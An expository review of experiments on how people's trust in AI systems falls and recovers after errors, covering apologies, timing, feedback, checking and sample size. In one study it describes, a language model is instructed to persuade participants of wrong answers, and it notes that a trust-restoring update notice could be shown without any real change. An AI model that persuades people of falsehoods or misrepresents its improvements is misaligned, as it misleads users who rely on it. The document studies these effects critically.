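Participants, not the experimenter, should judge how severe an error is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 117 people rate 30 images that a classifier might wrongly flag as dangerous, and used the ratings to pick severe and mild errors. They then asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators or social media moderators and showed them a run of 14 images with at most one false alarm. Trust at the end averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones.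 The paper reports that severity explains 4% of the variance (a partial eta squared of 0.04), but its test statistics imply about 1%.

Freel and colleagues also conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high, but their experiment gives little reason to think that the military and social media groups differed. They base the conclusion on comparisons that reached significance only in the military role. Compared with no error, a severe error on the last image lowered trust by a sizeable amount in both roles, 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 in the social media role, and the overall model showed no significant effect involving the role.

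### Where the error falls in the sequence

Freel and colleagues found the lowest trust, 2.72, when a severe error came last. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, found nearly the opposite. Their 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after hearing an AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered, but reliance fell significantly only after early ones. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of a later error.

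Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, trace a similar conflict in older studies to the way researchers scored trust. In an invented example of how this can happen, trust starts at 6 out of 7, any error lowers it by 2 points, and each correct output afterwards restores half a point. One group sees an error on the second of ten trials and another group sees it on the tenth. Both groups rate their trust after every trial.

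| | Error on trial 2 | Error on trial 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop straight after the error | 2 points | 2 points |
| Average of all ten ratings | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Final rating | 6 | 4 |

Even if an early error and a late error reduce trust by the same amount, a researcher who averages the ratings will conclude that early errors are worse, because the average includes the early group's whole recovery. A researcher who uses only the final rating will conclude that late errors are worse, because the late group has had no time to recover.

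Freel and colleagues had people rate the classifier only once, at the end. People who saw the error on the first image then saw 13 correct classifications before the rating, while people who saw it on the last image saw none. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the error's position from that of the time since it happened. It is also uncertain whether errors that were both late and severe were especially harmful, because the interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08) once the researchers left out the groups that saw no error.

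Ebinger and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by asking for ratings before and after each failure. Their 40 participants could watch YouTube in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. On the third of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, not a significant difference. But with only 20 people in each group, the data are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by 19 percentage points more than an early one, or by 12 points less. The "early" failure also came after half an hour with similar automation, although the researchers told participants that each drive used a different version.

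The simplest experiment on repair fixes the error's position and gives every group the same number of correct outputs before and after it. In the study by Pareek and colleagues, the AI made only one mistake in each of its accurate phases, on the seventh trial. An experiment on timing needs ratings immediately before and after the error, and enough trials after it for trust to recover even in the group that sees the error late. Its results apply to the error's position within one session, not to good and bad sessions on separate days.

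### The machine's response and the comparison group

In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, participants judged an AI's labels for shapes or animals, half of them familiar and half obscure or invented. The AI was right on eight of the first ten items, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or nothing.

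The paper mostly compares the repairs with one another. The table converts those comparisons into differences from no repair, in points on a seven-point trust scale. The standard errors are about 0.18 for shapes and 0.19 for animals.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The paper ranks apology second, and apology was significantly better than denial in both tasks. But only the update notice was clearly better than silence. Apology's advantage over silence, about 0.3 points, is small enough to be due to chance, although it appeared in both tasks.

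The comparison with silence is also imperfect. Every message began with an acknowledgment that trust had suffered and ended with the hope that the participant would trust the AI again, while the baseline group saw no message. A neutral notice of similar length would have been a stricter control. The update notice also came with a six-second pause, added for realism, that the other groups did not get.

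*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* reports that after the robot apologised, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. The study had no group in which the robot said nothing after its error, so it is unknown how much of the recovery was due to the apology.

The same problem affects a study of language models. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Participants got one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of the system's capabilities, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered along the same curve in all three groups. Since every participant had an aid, all three may have helped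 equally, or none may have helped.

Some experiments compare the machine with a human to test whether people judge machines more harshly. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of a 2026 paper with the same title, reports that users forgave AI errors much less readily than human ones, even after an apology. It also reports that a simple apology by the AI was often insufficient and could do harm. *Trust violations due to error or choice* found no difference between human and robot partners. A vendor's summary is weak evidence for preferring one result to the other. A human comparison also doesn't replace a no-repair group, because an AI's apology may be less effective than a person's and still be better than no apology.

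Published reviews conflict on when the machine should deliver its message. Esterwood and Robert's review cites the simulated evacuation by Robinette, Howard and Wagner as evidence that promises work best soon after the error. Pak and Rovira describe the same experiment as showing the opposite. The original paper is a better starting point for anyone who wants to vary this delay.

### How small the effect is and how many people it takes

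Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis of robot studies with a no-repair condition covered 3,763 participants. Repair had a small but statistically significant overall benefit, and apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was too small to matter in practice and that the field needed to change direction.

Explanations did surprisingly well, given that the 2022 review counted one study in which they repaired trust and five in which they did not. A count like this treats every non-significant result as a failure, but small studies often miss modest effects, and one of the five had only 18 participants. Pooling the data can give a clearer result when several studies each find a small, inconclusive difference.

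An average can also hide the fact that some repairs work while others backfire. In Pareek and colleagues' shape task, the four messages raised trust by an average of only 0.2 points, although the update notice alone added 0.7. The meta-analysis is therefore a better reason to expect little from a typical verbal repair than to rule out every repair. Its studies also all involve robots, and a coding agent can do things that a warehouse robot usually can't, such as attaching the full test log to its apology.

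For anyone planning a new experiment, the main lesson of the meta-analysis concerns sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

By convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting one reliably requires 400 people per group. Very few of these experiments have close to that many. With groups of 80, Esterwood and Robert could reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Pareek and colleagues, with groups of 30 per task, could detect one of about 0.73. Martell and colleagues had about 23 people per aid, enough to detect a difference of about 0.83, so their finding that the aids did not differ rules out only large differences.

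When the true effect is small, a small study can reach significance only if chance has inflated its estimate, so its significant results tend to be exaggerated. Researchers can get by with fewer people if they take a baseline rating of trust and adjust for it, because much of the variation in trust exists before the error. They can also test fewer messages. At Pareek and colleagues' rate of $4 a person, an apology group and a silent group of 400 each would cost only $3,200.

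### The delay before measurement

The effect of a message can grow as well as fade within a session, so a single rating taken right after the message can miss much of its effect. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help. It told half the players only that it was busy and the others that it first had to help someone evacuate. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from about 8 to 4.26 after the curt refusal and to 4.74 after the explanation, a small difference for groups of 19. By the end of the game, trust had risen to 6.21 in the curt group and 7.89 in the explanation group, a significant difference.

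The longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game supports this result less strongly than the paper suggests. Scores fell by 6.35 points in the curt group and 5.79 in the explanation group. The paper contrasts a significant decline (p = 0.047) with a non-significant one (p = 0.09), but the two declines are almost the same size.

Trust can also recover quickly without any message. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, trust was already rising significantly 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully during the drive. Drivers watched the road more after the failure and went back to their videos just as quickly, but their trust ratings kept rising for longer.

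Recovery was slower in Martell and colleagues' trivia task, where trust in the model lagged well behind the perceived reliability of its answers. In their comments, participants expressed lasting distrust even though the later answers were accurate. In Mishler's seven drives, trust rose over the first three, fell after the roadworks and then climbed slowly. It levelled off over the last two drives, still below its earlier peak.

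These results can differ without conflicting because the researchers asked different questions. Once the car was driving normally again, Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers how much they trusted the system "at the moment". Martell and colleagues asked participants how reliable each answer was and how much they trusted the model overall. A correct fourth answer deserves a high reliability rating even if the third was wrong, but a rating of overall trust should still take the error into account. Mishler told participants to rate the system as a whole, across all the drives so far.

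The machine's record also helps to explain the slower recoveries. Martell and colleagues' model had answered 67% of questions correctly after the third question, 90% after the tenth and 95% after the twentieth. These percentages rise steeply and then flatten, much like the logarithmic curve that the researchers found for trust. Participants whose trust simply followed the model's accuracy would have shown a similar pattern without any lingering resentment. In Mishler's failure group, the car had a perfect record before the fourth drive and had failed on one drive in seven by the end. Participants would have had to ignore that failure for their trust to return fully to its earlier peak.

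Mishler and Chen (2020), in *The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems*, argue against the common practice of measuring trust only before and after a session, because it hides growth and decline in between. In their study, trust had returned by the last drive to about its level before the first, so two measurements would have missed the effect of the failure. Mishler suspects that some earlier studies found no loss of trust after a takeover request because they measured trust only after drivers had met three such requests, by which time it may have recovered.

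A reasonable minimum is one trust rating just before the error, one just after the machine's message and one at the end of the session, all with the same wording. Researchers should report how many minutes and outputs separate each rating from the error. The machine needs to produce several outputs between its message and the final rating, or the final rating will repeat the previous one.

### The claims these results support

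A sound single-session experiment supports a claim such as "Among adults recruited online, an apology after one false report raised trust by 0.3 points compared with silence, ten minutes and eight reports later." It can show that the apology caused the difference, which a survey or a usage log rarely can. If any part of the claim changes, such as the people, the error or the delay, the new claim is a prediction that needs its own test.

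Published conclusions often go further than the experiment supports. Martell and colleagues showed that a single error lowered trust at once and that the 17 correct answers after it restored trust only gradually. They write that early errors "may irrevocably damage" trust calibration and later adoption, but the logarithmic curve that describes their participants' trust was still rising at the end. The design also had no group with a late error, so it can't show that early errors are especially harmful.

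Researchers can conclude that an apology made no difference only if their study was large enough to detect a difference worth caring about and measured trust more than once. Webb and colleagues' first rating after the refusal, taken alone, would have met neither condition. A better report gives the range of effects consistent with the data, as with the 19 and 12 percentage points in the simulator study.

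A rise in trust doesn't show that people became better at using the machine. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 80% of the time in both the first and last phases, yet the update notice led the group that saw it to trust the AI more in the last phase than in the first. The AI's accuracy did improve after the notice, from 20% to 80%. But a company could show the same notice without changing the model, and the experiment doesn't show how long users would take to find out.

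Researchers can test for this by independently varying whether the machine apologises and whether it then improves. They also need to record which outputs people accept afterwards. Suppose that, with a coding agent that has not improved, an apology raises the acceptance of correct reports from 70% to 80% and of false reports from 30% to 40%. Discrimination, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.40 with or without the apology. Users trust the agent more, but they also accept a third more of its false reports.

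## Giving participants a way to find out that the machine was wrong

How long users take to find out that a machine hasn't improved depends on what happens to its errors after they accept them. Suppose a coding agent delivers 100 reports, 20 of them false, and a quarter of the false ones come to light because something breaks. The user sees 5 failures and 95 apparent successes. If *p* is the share of correct outputs and *s* is the share of errors that surface, the machine's apparent reliability is

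$$1 - s(1 - p)$$

By that calculation, the user would estimate that this agent is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. If no errors came to light, the estimate would be 100%, however often the agent was wrong. Another thousand reports would make the user more certain of the 95% estimate but would not bring it closer to 80%.

Experimenters usually reveal each error immediately, because they need trust to fall at a known moment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments, gives several reasons why errors are harder to detect in ordinary use. People mostly ask AI systems about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. Advice about money or diet may take months to prove wrong. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the assistant's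 advice, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

### Assistants that were always, sometimes or never right

Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Accuracy in the first two experiments averaged 49%, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

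The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. Because these experiments ran at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It also gave about half of them a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer to the last question.

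| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |

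Experiments 1 and 2 ended with a question the participant felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, the last question was one they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The 67% is the share of people who gave up a correct answer because a previously perfect assistant told them to. Feedback taught participants to use the assistant's record, but this design can't show whether it also helped them tell the same assistant's correct advice from its wrong advice.

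Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% was not significant. With about 48 people in each group, the data are compatible with the helpful assistant being from 30 percentage points less persuasive to 10 points more. With feedback, it was 46 points more persuasive.

People can sometimes judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) found that without feedback, participants' trust ratings reflected how often an adviser agreed with them but not how accurate it was. Agreement is useful evidence for people who are usually right. Jones and colleagues deliberately made it uninformative. Their participants had been wrong on half of the first four questions, and every assistant agreed with them half the time. Their result without feedback therefore applies best to subjects the user knows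 little about. It applies less well to developers asking about their own code, who are better able to judge the answers.

Even so, participants noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with participants who got no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false, over the first four conversations. But resisting those false answers did not make them warier of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

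In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either a language model or another participant, always with feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65%. On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. Nobody told participants who their adviser was, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, so the results don't show that people prefer advice labelled as AI. The model also wrote messages about four times as long, and the human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand.

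Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it, which left little room for a rise. But it argued for a true answer more often in first conversations than in last ones. In a fairer comparison in the same paper, a perfect record raised the model's success from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably adds some trust.

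These results come from five short conversations in one sitting, and participants were not paid for accuracy. They received either fully authoritative feedback or none, and the model was trying to persuade them of false answers. An assistant that errs by accident might argue less skilfully. Even with feedback, people would also find it harder to learn about an assistant that is wrong one time in five than one that is wrong every time.

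### Learning to correct a misleading confidence score

With prompt feedback, people can also learn which of a machine's answers to trust. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots. An AI picked one colour as the more common and gave a confidence score. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw the result. The colours were equally common and the AI was right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by learning what the scores meant.

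The confidence scores were undistorted for one group, too high for another, too low for a third, and reversed for a fourth, so that low confidence signalled a correct answer. Between the first ten and last ten of the 50 trials, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with undistorted scores, from 55% to 87% when scores were too high, from 62% to 88% when they were too low, and from 42% to 69% when they were reversed.

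Li and Steyvers explain this with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The term *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is the weight they give to the score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the score at face value. After each trial, the person compares the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with their estimate, and the difference δ = *g* − *v* changes both terms:

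$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,\delta \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α vary between people and between correct and wrong answers. Participants began with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. With those values, a person who sees a confidence score of 90% estimates an 89% chance that the AI is right. If the AI is wrong, δ is −0.89. In the group shown confidence scores that were too high, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. At those rates, *b* falls to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person estimates an 82% chance that it is right.

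Every update requires a value for *g*, so a user who never learns whether an answer was right can't calculate δ. A user who assumes answers are right unless told otherwise sets *g* to 1 and trusts the machine more after each undetected error.

In the group with reversed scores, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. In the model, this failure results from very slow updating of *w*. But Li and Steyvers identified the non-learners by their poor accuracy late in the session, so a low estimated learning rate is partly a restatement of that failure. The task was also unusually favourable to learning. A perfect observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the scores alone, and the experiment took about nine minutes.

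### How experience changes checking

Outside the laboratory, users often have to check an answer to find out whether it was right. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, uses a computer simulation to study this problem. The simulation assumes that simulated users learn whether an AI's answer was right only if they verify it, and that using an answer without verifying it gives them a weaker signal biased towards success. It also assumes that on harder tasks the AI errs more often, checking takes more effort, and a check is less likely to catch an error.

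Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, observed how people's checking changed with experience. They trained 88 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft, then gave them an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis for each fault. Before confirming a diagnosis, students could open tank levels, flow rates and graphs to check it. The aid gave half of them 5 correct diagnoses and the other half 20, and half of each group also received a wrong one at the start. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis. Students could discover the early error without being told, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair.

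Among students who received 20 correct diagnoses and no early error, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks. An early error lowered trust sharply, and trust recovered slowly over the following blocks. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early error checked more throughout the session, opening 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. A trust questionnaire near the end would have suggested that the effect of the early error was wearing off, when it was still affecting how much students checked.

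Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The number of earlier correct diagnoses made no significant difference, with 6 of 44 students following the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 5 of 44 after twenty, but eleven errors in total are too few to rule out a difference. A run of correct diagnoses raised trust without a detectable effect on checking, while a single early error affected trust, checking and the chance of following bad advice.

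These students had trained for hours, checking took only a few clicks, and the experimenters had told them to check every diagnosis. People with less reason to check may check less over time. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 people answer questions about news videos over three rounds, most of them with an AI assistant. As the rounds went on, fewer people watched the relevant passage and more relied on the assistant alone. For one group, the assistant began giving false answers without warning in the third round. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where participants had not watched the passage, yet their confidence stayed high. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the passage for 15.7% of answers when the assistant was deceptive and 7.9% when it was helpful, so a minority may have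 become suspicious.

People's reports of their own checking can be misleading. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reported a strong habit of verifying output, but they checked less in the second half of the session while their trust rose. Fatigue is one explanation, but probably not the only one. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) gave 47 people 50 tasks, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions. Overreliance rose and decision time fell in both groups.

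Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose a check deducts 1 point from the user's score, always reveals the truth, and prevents a 10-point loss if the output is wrong. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds 10%, so a user who believes the agent is right 95% of the time has good reason to stop. But if an update then lowers the agent's reliability to 70%, that user may not find out.

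### When and how the truth comes out

A designer can decide which errors surface, when they surface and what participants must do to find them.

| Feedback | Example in real use | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Code that won't run | Show the correct answer after each output |
| Delayed | A bug that appears several jobs later | Reveal the error after a fixed number of further outputs |
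| Partial | A manager's spot checks, or faults that only sometimes cause a crash | Reveal the truth about a fixed share of outputs or errors |
| None | Advice on a question that nobody settles | Reveal nothing until the debriefing |
| At a cost to the user | Running tests or opening a cited source | Offer a check that costs time or points |
| In a later session | A colleague who finds the fault next week | Keep the first session's work and let it fail in the second |

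Immediate feedback suits experiments on apologies and other ways of repairing trust, because every participant has to know that something went wrong. It also gives participants their best chance to learn. But a study needs a group without feedback to show that feedback caused the learning, since people may improve through practice alone.

With partial feedback, the way the designer chooses what to reveal affects how participants judge the machine. If a random fifth of all outputs are audited, participants get a fair sample of the machine's work. If only a quarter of the errors are revealed, participants who assume that all other outputs were correct will overestimate the machine's reliability, as in the example of the 100 reports. Researchers should then compare participants' estimates with both the actual reliability (80%) and the apparent reliability (95%), because someone who answers 95%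 has learned accurately from misleading evidence and doesn't necessarily have poor judgement.

Delayed feedback separates the time of an error from the time of its discovery. Suppose an agent makes an error on job 3 of 12, and one group learns of it at once while another learns after job 9. The first group then has nine jobs left in which to recover trust, and the second has only three. As with early and late errors, both groups need the same number of jobs after the discovery, so the second group's session must be longer. A third group that never learns of the error would show how trust develops while the error stays hidden. Researchers should also count the outputs that people accepted unchecked between the error and its discovery, because this further reliance is part of the harm of finding out late. Jones and colleagues compared only prompt feedback with none, and Li and Steyvers gave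 everyone immediate feedback, so neither study shows how much a delay matters.

When getting feedback takes effort, the designer has to decide what counts as a check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can look up a fact, regenerate the answer or ask for the system's reasoning, while users of many decision aids have no practical way to check at the time. Only looking up the fact provides ground-truth feedback, because the other two methods rely on the same machine. A log should therefore record each method separately. Checking should also take little enough effort to be worthwhile at the machine's actual reliability.

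Participants who check more often also see more errors, so comparing frequent and infrequent checkers doesn't separate the effect of the evidence from differences between the people. Researchers can address this by pairing each participant with someone who sees the same results at the same points in the task but has no choice about checking. Any difference in what the two learn then comes from having to decide whether to check and make the effort to do so.

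An error that surfaces in a later session comes closest to the case of the payment module. Participants approve an agent's work in the first session. In the second, they rate their trust, see a test fail because of the earlier work, and rate their trust again. A comparison group sees the failure in the first session. Before revealing the failure in the second session, the researcher should ask whether participants have already found a problem. Afterwards, the researcher should ask whom they blame, because people who approved the work may blame themselves as well as the agent. The error must be harmless between sessions, because a full debriefing after the first would reveal it.

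### Recording whether participants noticed

People don't always take in the feedback they are shown. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI was right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the estimate did not change.

Some of these unchanged estimates were probably reasonable. If someone starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it the weight of ten earlier observations, a value the analysis uses for some participants, one more correct answer should raise the estimate to only 82%, while a wrong answer should lower it to 73%. Few people would bother to enter a two-point change on a slider, and estimates did change more often when the outcome was further from what the person expected. But participants who never changed their estimates finished an average of 29.5 percentage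 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the rest, so ignoring small changes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A log of clicks also cannot show whether participants took in what they opened. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation after the final decision and asked students what the aid had proposed and what the readings had shown. Of the eleven who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen. One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. The log alone would not have distinguished this student from the four who could not recall the readings.

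A button on every output can let participants flag problems, and the researcher can ask at the end of the session how many outputs were wrong and which ones. This is better than asking "Was that output right?" after every error, which would make participants more alert for the rest of the session. These checks are especially important in a group without feedback, because some participants will recognise errors from their own knowledge.

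Researchers should record separately whether participants notice an error and whether they act on it. In Experiment 1 of Jones and colleagues' study, participants rated the assistant that had never been right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still adopted its answer to the last question. Researchers should also record when each participant first noticed an error, so that they can measure changes in trust from that moment as well as from the error itself.

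## Spreading an experiment over days or weeks

Some of the field's earliest experiments lasted several days. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for three days. Participants could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each. The first fault came on trial 26, whereas in Esterwood and Robert's warehouse task the robot made its first error on the third box.

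Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) write in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, a 2024 paper, describes a different schedule, in which the pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. Both accounts can be right if the second fault lasted through the third day. Low trust at the end would then reflect a pump that was still broken, so it is worth checking the original schedule before citing the study on recovery.

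Lee and Moray also fitted a time-series model to the ratings. In simplified form, trust after trial *t* depends on trust after the previous trial and on the machine's latest performance *P*:

$$T_t = \phi\,T_{t-1} + a\,P_t$$

The coefficient φ is the share of earlier trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If φ is 0.8, the effect of an error shrinks by a fifth with each trial, and 11% of it remains after ten trials. Because the equation measures time in trials, a night between two trials has the same effect as a short pause, so the model can't show how the nights affected trust.

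Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own ability. Self-confidence matters more in a longer experiment because people get better at the task. An operator who switches to manual control on the third day may trust the automation as much as before but have learned to do the task well by hand. Researchers studying reliance over several days should therefore ask participants about their self-confidence in every session.

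### Eight sequences of good and bad sessions

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, varied the machine's performance from one session to the next. They asked people recruited online to find homes for imaginary tenants in three sessions, held two days apart, and analysed data from 201 who completed all three. Each session had two searches, and in each only one of 12 houses met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent and a supermarket nearby. Finding it earned the participant 25 pence. Participants could look through the houses themselves or ask an assistant for a suggestion.

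Both of the assistant's suggestions were right in a good session and wrong in a bad one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight possible sequences of three good or bad sessions, and 24 to 26 people completed each sequence.

People who asked for a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time in good sessions and 15% in bad ones, a discrimination of 0.47. They could check the suggested house against the requirements before submitting it, so this figure reflects that checking as well as their sense of when to trust the assistant.

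After each session, participants completed the 12-item trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, scored as a single total. Trust fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one. In the group that had one bad session and then two good ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted that trust would not recover significantly from a bad start. They suggest that it may have recovered because participants thought the system was learning.

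The researchers left 26 people out of the trust analysis because they had never asked for a suggestion and so had nothing to judge. The reported degrees of freedom imply that 154 people remained in the main analysis, or about 19 per sequence. With so few people in each sequence, the analysis could easily have missed moderate differences.

### Whether the first session counts for more

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter across sessions as well as within them. Their main evidence is that trust averaged over all three sessions was significantly higher in the good-bad-bad group than in the bad-bad-good group (p = 0.013), although both groups had one good session.

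A simple model shows why this average can't settle the matter. Suppose trust equals the machine's success rate so far, with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added so that it starts at 0.5. After *n* sessions, *s* of them good, trust is

$$T_n = \frac{1+s}{2+n}$$

A good first session raises trust to 0.67, and two bad ones then lower it to 0.50 and 0.40. If the good session comes last, trust goes from 0.33 to 0.25 to 0.40. Both groups end at 0.40 because the model gives every session equal weight. But the three scores average 0.52 when the good session comes first and 0.33 when it comes last, because an early success raises all three scores and a late one raises only the last. Averaging causes the same problem when studies compare early and late errors within one sitting.

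The average is higher with a good start even if people give more weight to recent sessions. The table compares the running success rate with a version of Lee and Moray's equation in which trust starts at 0.5 and, after each session, equals 60% of its previous value plus 40% of the session's score (1 if good, 0 if bad).

| Sequence | Success rate: final trust | Success rate: average | Recent sessions count more: final trust | Recent sessions count more: average |
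|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-bad-bad | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Bad-good-bad | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Bad-bad-good | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

In the second model, people whose good session came last end with twice as much trust as those whose good session came first, but their average trust is lower.

The running success rate also fits several other results. Among the three groups with one good session, it predicts the largest gap in average trust between good-bad-bad and bad-bad-good, the only pair that differed significantly. Good-bad-bad and bad-good-good did not differ significantly, which Tolmeijer and colleagues see as further support for first impressions because the bad-good-good group had more good advice. But the model predicts almost equal averages for these groups, 0.52 and 0.48 respectively. It also explains the second rise in trust in the bad-good-good group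 without any impression of learning, because the success rate rises from 0.33 to 0.50 to 0.60.

The model fits other results less well. It predicts a gap of 0.19 between good-good-bad and bad-good-good, but the researchers found no significant difference. It also predicts only slightly more trust after three good sessions (0.74) than after good-good-bad (0.67), whereas participants trusted the assistant significantly more after three good sessions than after any sequence with two good sessions. A bad session may lower trust by more than a good one raises it.

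Published models allow for this asymmetry. In Yang, Schemanske and Searle's own experiment, which took about half an hour, 75 people completed 40 image-recognition trials with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Failures changed their trust more than successes did, and a failure did more damage when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The researchers describe a model in which trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution between 0 and 1 whose mean is

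$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

In a simple version, α and β both start at 1. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If both amounts are 1, the result is the running success rate. A larger amount for failures makes trust easier to lose than to gain. Trust also becomes more stable over time, because each new outcome is a smaller part of the record.

This version ignores order whatever the two amounts are, so trust ends at the same level after good-bad-bad as after bad-bad-good. In Lee and Moray's equation, trust ends higher after bad-bad-good. Neither model predicts higher final trust after good-bad-bad, so that result would be evidence that first impressions affect trust.

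A cleaner test compares good-bad-bad with bad-good-bad, or good-bad-good with bad-good-good. The two sequences in each pair have the same number of good sessions and the same last session, so on average only the order of the first two sessions can make the final scores differ. Tolmeijer and colleagues have made their data public, so others can run these comparisons.

First impressions could also matter by changing how much advice people go on to see. When the groups in Tolmeijer and colleagues' usage tables are pooled, 59% of people with a bad first session asked for a suggestion on the first search of the second session, compared with 73% of those with a good one. Part of this gap existed before anyone had seen any advice, since the figures for the very first search were 66% and 71%.

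Among people who then saw a correct suggestion on the first search of the second session, 48% of those with a bad start and 51% of those with a good start submitted it. These groups contain only about 31 and 37 people, but the pattern suggests that a bad start does more to discourage some people from asking for suggestions than to make them reject the good ones they see.

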